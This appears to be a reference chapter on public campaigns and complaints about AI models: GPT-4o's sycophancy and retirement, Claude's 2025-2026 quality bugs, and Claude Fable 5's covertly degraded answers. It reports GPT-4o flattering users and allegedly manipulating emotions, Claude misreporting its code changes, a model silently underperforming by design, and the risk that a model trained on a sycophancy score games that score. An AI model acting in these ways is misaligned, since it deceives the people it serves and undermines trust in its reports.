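| Add an opt-in test phase before some launches | OpenAI promised this only "in some cases", which makes it hard to hold the company to |
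| Give more weight to long-term satisfaction | OpenAI hasn't published the weights |

The clearest evidence concerns testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), staff scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better), GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early tests with real users, the fast model gave flattering answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

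OpenAI substantially changed how it trains and tests its models, which is a level 4 change. This goes against the third expectation, because the screenshots people had posted took little effort. OpenAI changed the prompt first, then rolled back the update, then changed its training. The ease of each fix explains that order, but not why OpenAI continued after the rollback had quietened the complaints. The episode didn't reach level 5, because the written rule against flattery already existed.

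If a company trains a model to lower a score and then reports a similar score as proof of success, that score may overstate the improvement, because the model may have learned what the scoring system misses. OpenAI later made GPT-5 warmer after users found it too formal, adding touches such as "Good question", and announced that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. But in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that "Great question!" was now appearing in answers where it hadn't before. Some users wanted warmth badly enough to campaign for GPT-4o's return, so OpenAI was under pressure from both sides.

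OpenAI's commercial incentives also remained. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This doesn't prove that OpenAI went back to rewarding flattery, but HH had done well at getting users to return.

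OpenAI has also extended its tests to related harms. That same month, it reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes long conversations with simulated users that test whether the model encourages emotional reliance. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Emotional reliance overlaps with flattery, but a model can flatter users without making them dependent on it.

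Claude's flattery now seems to depend heavily on the subject. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to check whether Claude pushed back, held its position and kept its praise in proportion when people sought personal guidance. In the results Willison quoted in May 2026, 9% of these conversations contained sycophantic behaviour, but the share was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. These percentages aren't comparable with OpenAI's scores, which use a different scale and different conversations, but they suggest that a low average can hide a much higher rate in the kinds of conversation that worried people in April 2025.

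The Astra card also describes a safer way to use complaints. OpenAI collected conversations in which users had flagged factual errors in earlier models' answers, then checked whether Astra made any error and whether it repeated the one the user had reported. The complaints help select difficult questions, but Astra is scored on the accuracy of its new answers, regardless of whether the users who complained would have liked them.

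## The campaign to keep GPT-4o, 2025–2026

In April 2025 users mocked GPT-4o for flattering them, and OpenAI withdrew the update responsible. Four months later the company removed the model from ChatGPT, and thousands of people demanded it back. Their campaign, named after the hashtag #keep4o, got access restored within days. It lost every later dispute with OpenAI, although it became louder and better organised.

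### Removal and return in August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and GPT-4o disappeared from each ChatGPT account as the new model arrived. Willison noted that OpenAI gave no deprecation period, during which an old version stays available while people prepare to move. When users reopened a GPT-4o conversation, GPT-5 continued it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) calculates that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI marked GPT-4o's departure by having it write its own eulogy during the launch broadcast.

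Complaints soon filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. For some people, the change had broken the way they worked. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that others announced they had stopped paying. Part of the anger was about GPT-5's automatic switcher, which chose between versions of the model and failed for part of the first day. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Sam Altman wrote that this failure had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

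On 8 August Altman told Reddit users that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers, and that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to support it. By 12 August the model was back in the menu for all paying users, but not for free users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

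The episode partly fits the expectation that publics form where feedback channels fail. Because OpenAI gave no warning, nobody could object through a feedback channel beforehand. Its support staff may even have misled someone who asked. In *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user wrote that customer support had confirmed in June that OpenAI would not remove any existing models when it released GPT-5. But the public existed before the removal. The largest petition to keep GPT-4o began in April 2025, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI).

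### The dispute over which model was answering

After access to GPT-4o was restored, users who selected it could still get answers from another model. On 2 September OpenAI announced a router, a system that decides which model handles a message. Whatever model the user had selected, the router would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which takes longer to work out its answers. Late that month users noticed that another model was answering some of their emotional conversations. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on 27 September that the system could switch models in the middle of a chat.

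The campaigners now had a different complaint, and in new petitions they asked OpenAI to stop passing off other models as GPT-4o. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) reported that users had sent thousands of support tickets while OpenAI's status page listed the service as "Fully Operational". The page may have been accurate in a narrow sense, since the router was working as OpenAI had designed it. OpenAI explained the switching between models but did not end it.

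OpenAI saw a risk in the conversations that campaigners most wanted to protect. In August it had said that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o partly by reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits* reports that Altman felt uneasy about people's attachment to particular models. Families had also begun to sue the company. In November, seven further lawsuits alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions during long conversations.

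This made testimony a risky way to argue. If a woman described how she relied on GPT-4o for comfort on bad nights, OpenAI could read her description as evidence of the problem. People who wrote more movingly about their attachment may have done more to confirm the company's worry.

### Retirement and after

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It wrote that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models offered the personality and creative help people had missed. It also said that retiring old models let it focus on the ones most people used. OpenAI did not mention emotional reliance or the lawsuits in the notice, so outsiders can't tell how much either influenced the decision.

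Campaigners disputed the 0.1% figure. *Save GPT-4o*, a petition to open-source the model, called it skewed because ChatGPT had been switching users automatically for months. The press release added that OpenAI was counting free users, who couldn't select GPT-4o. This is a fair objection to the percentage. If, hypothetically, 5% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose the model. But the number of people would be the same. On the campaigners' own estimate of about 800 million users, 0.1% is at most 800,000 people a day, which is still a very large number to disappoint.

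The figure also measured how many people used the model, while much of the campaigners' case concerned how heavily some users relied on it. *Open Source GPT-4o*, another petition, presents the model as a lifeline for neurodivergent people, people in grief, veterans and insomniacs. In the campaign's own survey of 604 users, 79% of those who used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid said the router had made it harder or impossible to use. Committed supporters were probably the most likely to respond, so the survey can't show how common such difficulties were, but it does identify a group whose needs a daily usage figure would miss.

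They also accused OpenAI of breaking its word. Altman had promised plenty of notice, and users got 15 days. According to the press release, he had also said in a livestream on 29 October that OpenAI had no plans to retire GPT-4o. OpenAI gave more notice for retirements later that year, with 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3. The company may have learned from the campaign, though it did not say so.

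Three days before the retirement, campaigners demanded renewed access, a signed apology and the release of GPT-4o's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They threatened a mass cancellation if OpenAI refused. The company retired the model on schedule.

OpenAI gave extra time with GPT-4o only to organisations, which usually have more bargaining power than individual subscribers. Businesses, large organisations and educational institutions could use the model inside Custom GPTs until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers* had asked for a "Legacy Access" switch that would keep the model available indefinitely. OpenAI lets large organisations and educational institutions switch on some other old models, but only for a limited transition, according to its *Legacy Model Access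 for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Paying users could still reach o3 and GPT-4.5 through their settings in May 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would retire them.

On 28 February more than 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. They brought hundreds of paper cranes and put up messages about how GPT-4o had helped people in daily life. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least to promise not to delete them. The coalition argued that OpenAI had rated GPT-4o as low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. But those ratings don't cover emotional reliance, the risk OpenAI had raised in public.

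In October the campaigner BlueBeba proposed a policy for archiving retired models. He compared the weights to a finished dish, which OpenAI could hand over without the recipe. 量子位 reported on 11 October that OpenAI had still not responded. The petition from April 2025 then had 23,930 signatures, while one from February asking for the weights had 472. Most supporters apparently wanted to talk to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and few of them could run the weights themselves.

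Anthropic had already made a similar commitment in November 2025, when it promised to keep the weights of every model it had released publicly for as long as the company exists. It also let paying users keep using Claude Opus 3 after retiring the model in January 2026. Storing weights is a much smaller step than publishing them, because publication can't be reversed and would let anyone run GPT-4o without OpenAI's router.

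GPT-4o is still available through OpenAI's developer API after its retirement from ChatGPT. *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (Digital Matters, 2026) reports that OpenAI is due to remove it from the API on 14 January 2027.

The table rates OpenAI's response to each demand on this reference's five-step scale. Retiring a model is a level 5 decision, but retiring one despite a campaign is not a change in the campaign's favour.

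| Period | What campaigners wanted | OpenAI's response | Level of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-4o back in ChatGPT | Restored it for paying users and promised notice of any later removal | 3 for access, 5 for the promise, which set no number of days |
| September 2025 | An end to switching models during a chat | Explained the switching and kept it | 1 |
| November–December 2025 | GPT-4o's warmth and creativity | Changed the personality of new models and added tone settings | Probably 4 for the models, 2 for the settings |
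| January–February 2026 | Continued access | Retired GPT-4o on the announced date | None |
| July–October 2026 | Published weights, or a promise not to delete them | No response by 11 October | None |

### What people could ask for

Users could not rate new answers from GPT-4o while it was missing from their accounts in August 2025. They could give a GPT-5 answer a thumbs-down to mark it as poor, but they could not use the rating to ask OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o, give more warning next time or explain who had made the decision.

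People can use a petition to state such a demand and count its supporters, and testimony to explain why it matters to them. Campaigners collected more than 1,070 accounts in an archive they named the 4o Resonance Library, including one from a musician who had begun writing again after an accident disabled one arm. The hashtag helped strangers who missed GPT-4o find the petition, read the accounts and add their own.

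*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts with the hashtag, published by 381 accounts from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and developed ten labels for what people expressed. About 13% of the posts expressed practical dependence, such as one in which a creative professional called the sudden loss of GPT-4o "a huge blow to business". About 27% expressed attachment, and 6% expressed both, so roughly a third expressed at least one of the two. Most of the rest received no label.

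Users could be so attached to GPT-4o that even a better model would not satisfy them. One user, who had a ChatGPT companion called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

Using lists of words and phrases, Lai then found that posts about losing a choice were more likely than others to mention rights, consent or having a say. Such language appeared in 27.7% of posts that mentioned lost choice and 14.9% of the others, a risk ratio of 1.85 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.68). Lai found no clear link between lost choice and the language of grief or friendship.

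The most striking result is that 16 of the 31 posts (52%) that used words such as "forced" or "imposed" also made rights claims. The share was 15% among the 41 posts that described the lost choice in milder terms, and about the same among posts that barely mentioned it or didn't mention it at all. The average account wrote almost four posts, so a few prolific people may have written many of the 31. The word lists are also close in meaning, since complaining that OpenAI forced a model on you is similar to complaining about consent. Lai treats the pattern as suggestive and does not claim that losing a choice caused people to demand rights.

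The campaign was less careful with these numbers. In its press release, it claimed that Lai had proved that a user whose agency is violated is twice as likely to join the resistance. But everyone in Lai's sample was already posting under the hashtag, and Lai compared only how they worded their posts.

Wu's study covers a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and includes 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Wu defined each category and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to GPT-4o, to sort the posts. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to interpret, 27,560 contained at least one claim.

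| What posts asked for | Share of posts with a claim |
|---|---|
| Accountability, such as an explanation or apology | 46% |
| Restored or continued access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| An end to routing and other changes to the model's behaviour | 21% |
| Users' control over which model they use | 20% |
| An end to portraying users as addicted or deluded | 13% |
| Respect for the rights and welfare of people or AI | 12% |
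| Fair notice and an adequate replacement | 12% |
| Long-term preservation, including published weights | 4% |
| Compensation | 1% |

Posts could make more than one claim, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Posts that made only other demands outnumbered those that asked only for access by about three to one. Some of these other demands responded to OpenAI's conduct during the campaign. In November 2025, for instance, a member of OpenAI's technical staff publicly called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and wrote that they hoped it would die soon.

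Accountability was the most common claim in Wu's data, ahead of restored access, but the figures are totals for the whole eight months and can't show whether the campaign's priorities changed over time. The ranking also depends on Wu's decision not to count the hashtag by itself as a request for access, although every post contained the words "keep4o".

The sorting is not fully tested either. In Wu's preliminary check, five AI models and one human researcher labelled 200 posts, but only for the reasons people gave for keeping GPT-4o. Any two labellers' choices for a post overlapped by about 70% on average. Wu hadn't yet run the same check on claims, and different coding could easily erase a gap of four percentage points, so the wide range of demands is a safer finding than their exact order.

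The hashtag names one model, yet people used it to ask for explanations, better procedures and control. That range counts against a strict reading of the expectation that a format limits what people can ask for. OpenAI's response was much narrower and addressed the parts of the complaint that it could turn into product features. It wrote that requests for GPT-4o's return had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now adjust the newer models' warmth and enthusiasm.

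OpenAI then cited the same improvements as a reason for retiring GPT-4o. Campaigners had explained in detail what they valued about the old model, and OpenAI said those explanations helped it build the replacement. Their posts were both protest and unpaid product research, which is co-articulation in Marres's sense, and they helped OpenAI retire the model the campaigners wanted to keep.

### Whether later models were less empathetic

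Many campaigners said the newer models were cold and had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this claim with 14 scripted conversations. They sent each conversation's ten messages to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and repeated each conversation five times per model. In one conversation a lonely retiree comes to depend on the chatbot, in another a user has panic attacks, and in a third a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in distress.

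This produced 2,100 answers, which another language model scored from 1 to 10 on six measures. The averages for the three most relevant measures were:

| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy could easily be due to chance, but the other two differences are unlikely to be. The models could differ far more in a single conversation than they did on average. With the 17-year-old, GPT-4o's score for detecting a crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third answers, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. With the user who had panic attacks, GPT-4o gave safer advice, scoring 9.68 against GPT-5-mini's 7.64.

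The crisis scores give some support to OpenAI's concern about people who turned to GPT-4o when they were most vulnerable. The empathy result is weaker evidence against the campaigners. All three models scored close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference to show, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. The first author founded the company that makes the scoring system, and no human experts checked its scores.

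The tested models also differed from the ones people were arguing about. Keeman and Keeman used the API with a short standard prompt, without ChatGPT's own instructions or its memory of past conversations. GPT-5-mini is a smaller version of GPT-5, and most campaigners were probably comparing GPT-4o with larger models. According to Wu, the newest fixed version of GPT-4o in the API dates from November 2024, so the test may have missed later changes that ChatGPT users liked.

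Keeman and Keeman suggest that users remembered GPT-4o's best moments because its answers were more variable. Its empathy scores did vary more than GPT-5-mini's, but o4-mini's varied even more, and there was no comparable campaign to keep that model. They reply that few ordinary users talked to o4-mini, which is possible, but they didn't test it.

People may also have used "empathy" to mean several things that the scores don't measure. Among the posts in Wu's collection that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship and 31% cited its style, which includes humour, rhythm and creativity. A new model can respond to sadness just as well without knowing the jokes a user shared with GPT-4o.

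### Why the pressure worked only once

The campaign failed even though it was more active on X than the earlier protest OpenAI had given way to. Wu found that posting under the hashtag was highest around the retirement in February 2026, exceeding its August 2025 peak. The hashtag understates the earlier protest, though, because much of it took place on Reddit.

In August the campaigners had allies, and OpenAI had no good answer to their complaints. The launch was already going badly, and other users were complaining because they wanted different old models or the model menu back. OpenAI had been running GPT-4o for everyone only days earlier, so restoring it for paying users was probably easy. Altman could also agree to restore it without promising to keep it permanently. By January the company had newer models with adjustable personalities, lawsuits over GPT-4o, and almost six months of data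 on how many people still selected it.

Hirschman's account of exit and voice, which Lai and Wu both use, explains part of this. Lai argues that people protested because leaving was hardly an option. ChatGPT was central to their work or study, and a companion who existed only in GPT-4o couldn't move to a rival's service. Posts about switching were rare in Lai's sample, and only 2% of the posts Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives. On Hirschman's reasoning, the campaigners were also easy to refuse, because a company has less to fear from customers who feel unable to leave.

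The evidence for this reading has gaps. People who had happily moved to another chatbot had little reason to keep posting #keep4o, so both studies probably undercount exit. Three days before the retirement, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on users who were making their own replacements. Some users also cancelled their subscriptions in August, and campaigners planned a mass cancellation for February. Without cancellation figures for either month, outsiders can't test whether lost subscriptions decided the outcome.

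Marres's theory also explains how OpenAI learned the size of its opposition. When Altman announced that usage would determine how long GPT-4o stayed, choosing it from a menu became a kind of vote. The announcement is an example of codification because it defined what counted as support. Free users had no vote, and petition signatures did not count toward the daily usage figure. Someone who used GPT-4o once a week for something important added less to that figure than someone who opened it every morning out of habit.

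A loose public can alarm a company because nobody knows how large it will become. In August OpenAI had to guess how many people would join the protest or stop paying. By conceding and restoring GPT-4o, it gained a way to count the people who used the model, and by January it could put them at 0.1% of users. The campaigners had no comparable measure of how much the model mattered.

The expectation about effort doesn't fit this campaign well. Quick posts on Reddit and X helped restore GPT-4o in a day, while the survey, the archive of testimony and the vigil brought no visible change. Marres's contrast between easy and demanding participation may still help explain what people learned or how long they stayed involved, since some were still campaigning 14 months after the first removal, but it doesn't explain what OpenAI was willing to do.

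Exit and voice therefore better explains why OpenAI was able to refuse, while Marres better explains why a dispute over one model became an argument about notice, consent and who decides. Her account also fits the campaigners' search for an institution that might overrule the company. Xu (2026) and a co-author addressed a survey report to the justice departments of California and Delaware as well as to OpenAI. The press release appealed to a Senate committee and to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a post on Google's developer forum, cites a #keep4o submission to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance and applies the same arguments to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

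OpenAI now faces a similar campaign over ChatGPT's voices. On 10 November 2026 it announced that it would retire the Standard and Advanced voice modes on 11 December. TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’* reports that users are furious. The petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) asks OpenAI to keep Standard Voice alongside its replacement, citing practical, professional, educational and accessibility uses.

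## Complaints that Claude's answers had got worse, 2025–2026

In August 2025, many developers felt that the Claude model they had chosen had become worse at writing code, although it was still available under the same name. Their complaint was vaguer than that of the GPT-4o campaigners, who could name the day their model disappeared from their menus.

The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025) describes complaints posted on Reddit, X and YouTube, mainly since late August. One Reddit user called Claude "significantly dumber" and wrote that it had ignored its own plan. Others complained that it misreported its changes to their code. Some suspected Anthropic of throttling Claude, or of saving money with a quantized version, which stores the model's numbers less precisely and so needs less computing power. Others blamed the users, saying their conversations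 might have grown too long or their code more complicated.

A screenshot of a coding mistake couldn't show whether Claude had got worse, because Claude had always made some mistakes. A new one looks the same whether Anthropic has weakened the model, a server has failed or the user has been unlucky. With GPT-4o, by contrast, anyone could see from a screenshot that the absurd compliments were a fault.

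The suspicion about money drew on the timing of the decline. *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a blog post by a paying user, pointed out that the decline overlapped with a crackdown on heavy use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The blogger cared little whether Anthropic had intended the decline: "Users don't experience intent; we experience results."

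Anthropic acknowledged the problem in stages. By 30 August it had reported that an upgrade to the software running Claude Opus 4.1 had made some answers worse for 56.5 hours. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, found this notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. On 9 September the company used an incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), to describe two further bugs and thank users for "detailed community reports". It published a full explanation on 17 September.

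### The three faults of August 2025

None of the faults changed the model itself. They affected the systems that run it, which are complicated because Anthropic uses three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) gives these details:

| Fault | Effect on answers | Began | Ended | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Some Claude Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs and got worse answers | 5 August | Fix began on 4 September and reached the last platform on 18 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August |
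| Corrupted text | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and obvious errors in code | 25 August | 28 August for Opus 4 and 4.1, 2 September for Sonnet 4 | Not published |
| Faulty word selection | The software sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | Not published |

The word-selection fault shows how a model's answers can get worse even when the model itself hasn't changed. Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token, which may be a word or part of one. Separate software then drops the least likely tokens and picks at random from the rest. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and under some conditions it returned completely wrong results. For example, the software might drop "Paris" after "The capital of France is" and choose from the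 remaining candidates.

In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most likely word was occasionally missing and added a workaround. They rewrote the code in August 2025 and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed the bug in the shortcut. The bug's appearance depended on factors such as which operations had run just before, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

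### Why the reports contradicted each other

People using the same model at the same time could have very different experiences. About 30% of those who used Claude Code while the routing fault was active had at least one message misrouted. The fault affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests to Claude through Google's cloud service.

The routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-ups usually went there too. Suppose 100 developers each send 50 requests, and 40 of the 5,000 (0.8%) are misrouted. If these were spread at random, about a third of the developers would get at least one, and hardly anyone would get more than two or three. With sticky routing, a single developer could get all 40. That developer would be sure that Claude had got much worse, while the other 99 would reasonably disagree because none of their requests had been misrouted.

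Stickiness may also help to explain how users could notice a fault that did not show in the company's averages. Suppose that Claude normally fails 20% of hard tasks, but fails 40% when a request goes to the wrong server. These rates are invented, since Anthropic published none. In the worst hour, with 16% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate would have been 23.2%. A standard statistical test would need about 2,600 tasks from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. A user stuck on the wrong server would need only about 80 from before and 80 from after, though that is still far more than a screenshot can show.

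Anthropic explained that it tested Claude before changing its systems, using benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and that it tried changes on small groups first. But in a passage that Willison quotes, the company admitted that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that checks only whether the finished program runs will pass an answer in which Claude made mistakes and then fixed them, but a user who watched this happen will remember the mistakes.

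Staff knew that online complaints had increased but had no good way to connect them to particular changes. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the same day the company adjusted how it spread requests across its servers. Such adjustments were routine, so nobody immediately linked the two.

Privacy rules slowed the investigation further. Anthropic limits how and when engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. When someone complained on X without attaching the conversation, the company learned that something was wrong, but its engineers couldn't examine the conversation. A thumbs-down is much more useful for finding a bug because it shares the conversation.

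Anthropic repaired the three faults, a level 1 change on this reference's scale. It rolled back some of its server software but didn't replace the model, so the repair wasn't level 3. It also replaced the shortcut for choosing words with an exact method that was slightly less efficient. Its changes to testing were level 4. The company added a check for unexpected characters, developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users. It also promised better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy.

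Anthropic asked users to keep sending reports through the thumbs-down button or Claude Code's bug command, and invited developers to share how they measured quality. Responding took more effort than giving a rating, because Anthropic wanted to know what specific changes people had noticed and to see examples of unexpected behaviour and patterns across different uses.

The 2025 case fits the expectation that publics form where feedback channels fail. Ratings again couldn't convey a pattern, and users went weeks without a visible explanation. But their posts helped Anthropic see that it had a problem more than they helped it identify the problem. If the company's account is accurate, many users were also wrong to conclude that it was cutting costs.

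### Claude Code in spring 2026

In March 2026 users again complained about Claude Code, and this time some had far better evidence. On 2 April Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the chipmaker AMD's AI group, posted a report on GitHub, the site where programmers share code and report bugs. According to VentureBeat (2026), she had analysed logs from 6,852 Claude Code sessions, containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening or editing a file). She concluded that since February Claude had been reasoning less, stopping early more often and editing code before reading enough of it.

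Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, thanked her and disputed her main conclusion. He said that a change she had taken as a sign of reduced reasoning only hid the reasoning from the screen, but that two other changes had probably affected users. In February Claude had begun setting its own thinking time, and in March Anthropic had lowered the default effort from high to medium. Users who wanted more reasoning could raise the effort setting again.

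Cherny had a point about the hidden reasoning, which made the amount of thinking hard to measure from outside. But the hidden reasoning doesn't explain the early stopping or the hasty edits, which anyone with the logs could count. Laurenzo therefore had better evidence that Claude Code's behaviour had changed than she had about why.

On 23 April the company published a fuller account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes:

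| Change | Effect | Active in 2026 | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | 4 March to 7 April | Anthropic restored high effort as the default |
| Clearing old reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour | A bug kept clearing it at every turn, so Claude forgot why it was doing things and repeated itself | 26 March to 10 April | Anthropic fixed the bug |
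| A prompt instruction limiting the length of answers | Coding got worse, with a 3% drop on one test | 16 to 20 April | Anthropic removed the instruction |

The changes affected different people at different times, so together they again looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The clearing bug probably led to a separate set of complaints. It made Claude Code reprocess text that it would normally have kept in temporary storage, and Anthropic thinks this used up people's allowances faster than they expected.

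Some users had helped to cause the first of these problems by complaining that, at high effort, Claude thought for so long that the program appeared to freeze. Anthropic responded by lowering the default to medium, and others then complained that Claude had become less intelligent. The company added notices explaining how to raise the effort again, but most people left it at medium. Anthropic gave more weight to what people wrote than to how many kept the medium setting, and reversed the change. OpenAI, by contrast, treated the number of people selecting GPT-4o as a measure of support for it.

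Anthropic's tests had missed all three problems, despite the improvements it had promised in September. Many staff were using a different build of Claude Code from the public, and two unrelated experiments hid the clearing bug from them. The bug appeared only when someone resumed a session after leaving it for an hour. Human and automated code reviews missed it, and finding the cause took more than a week.

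The length limit had passed several weeks of testing. Engineers found the 3% drop only when they removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. If the drop meant three more failures in every 100 tasks, a developer who gave Claude 20 tasks a day would see about three extra failures in a working week. Few people would notice that, and nobody could demonstrate it with one example.

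Fixing the clearing bug was level 1. Reversing the effort setting and deleting the length limit were level 2, because Anthropic had made both original changes deliberately. Anthropic also reached level 4 again by requiring a broad set of tests for every edit to Claude Code's prompt and slower rollouts for changes that might make the model less capable. More staff would use the public build, and a new account on X would explain product decisions. Anthropic also reset usage limits for all subscribers.

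Anthropic said the repairs were made possible by people who had used its feedback command or had "posted specific, reproducible examples online". This is unusually direct evidence that unsolicited feedback mattered, although it comes from a company trying to placate its customers. It also gives some support to the expectation that low-effort formats lead to shallow changes, since Anthropic singled out the reports that took work.

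This case fits the expectation about failed channels less well. Laurenzo filed her report on a GitHub page that Anthropic provides, and Cherny had answered her publicly by the time screenshots of the report spread on X on 11 April. The answer didn't calm people who thought it was wrong. According to Fortune (2026), users complained of feeling "gaslit", and several said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

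Those cancellations fit Hirschman's account. One X user remarked that Anthropic had finally admitted the problem on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The release may have influenced when Anthropic explained itself, but it can't have prompted the repairs, because Anthropic had made the last of them three days earlier. A general worry about losing customers may well have prompted the repairs.

### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

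In its April account, Anthropic wrote that "we never intentionally degrade our models." Less than seven weeks later, on 9 June 2026, it released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that intentionally degraded some answers without telling the user. The safeguard applied when the model detected work on cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

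*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that people learned of the limits from a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, the document in which the company describes a model's abilities and safety tests. No user had discovered them by noticing bad answers. Within hours of the release, researchers and developers were protesting on social media. Nathan Lambert, who had analysed GPT-4o's flattery the year before, called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called it "secret sabotage".

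By the next day Anthropic had apologised and agreed to make the limits visible. This was a level 5 change, because it altered a rule about whether Claude may weaken an answer without saying so. Quick posts were enough to bring it about, which counts against the expectation about effort, although many of the people posting were prominent in the field. They also had a great advantage over the Claude Code users, because they could quote the company's own description of what it was doing.

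Anthropic gave in to complaints about the restriction's secrecy but kept the restriction. It told Fortune (2026) that its terms forbid using Claude to build competing AI systems, and that it didn't want to help foreign adversaries improve theirs. Critics such as Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, had objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic could still use its best model for research that it prevented others from doing.

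### Waves of complaints with no known fault

In the second half of 2023, users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber". OpenAI denied making major changes to the model after release, and many observers attributed the complaints to changing expectations, as The Decoder recalls. The evidence that this was a false alarm is largely OpenAI's own denial. Cherny's denials in April 2026 show that a company can sincerely reject an accusation before it has found all its own bugs.

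Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes habituation as the process behind the expectations theory. A new model impresses people, but as they get used to it, they start to notice its flaws. They may also give it harder work. Someone who was delighted in March that Claude could write a small program may be annoyed in May that it can't reorganise a large one, and may remember the earlier model as better.

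Random variation can produce the same impression without any change in expectations. Suppose a model always fails 10% of tasks, and 100,000 people each give it 20 tasks a day. The average person sees two failures, but on any given day about 4,300 people will see five or more by chance. All of them could truthfully report that Claude had failed at least twice as often as usual. If one in 100 of them posted about it, there would be 43 new complaints every day about a model that hadn't changed. Other users who read these posts would probably start looking for failures and find some.

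A test that is too small can mislead people in the same way. On 12 April 2026 BridgeMind, which runs BridgeBench, a benchmark that tests whether models invent facts, announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had dropped from second place to tenth and lost 15 percentage points of accuracy. It presented this as proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the earlier score came from six tasks and the later one from 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score had fallen by only 2.2 points, and most of the larger difference seemed to come from a single result that nobody had repeated.

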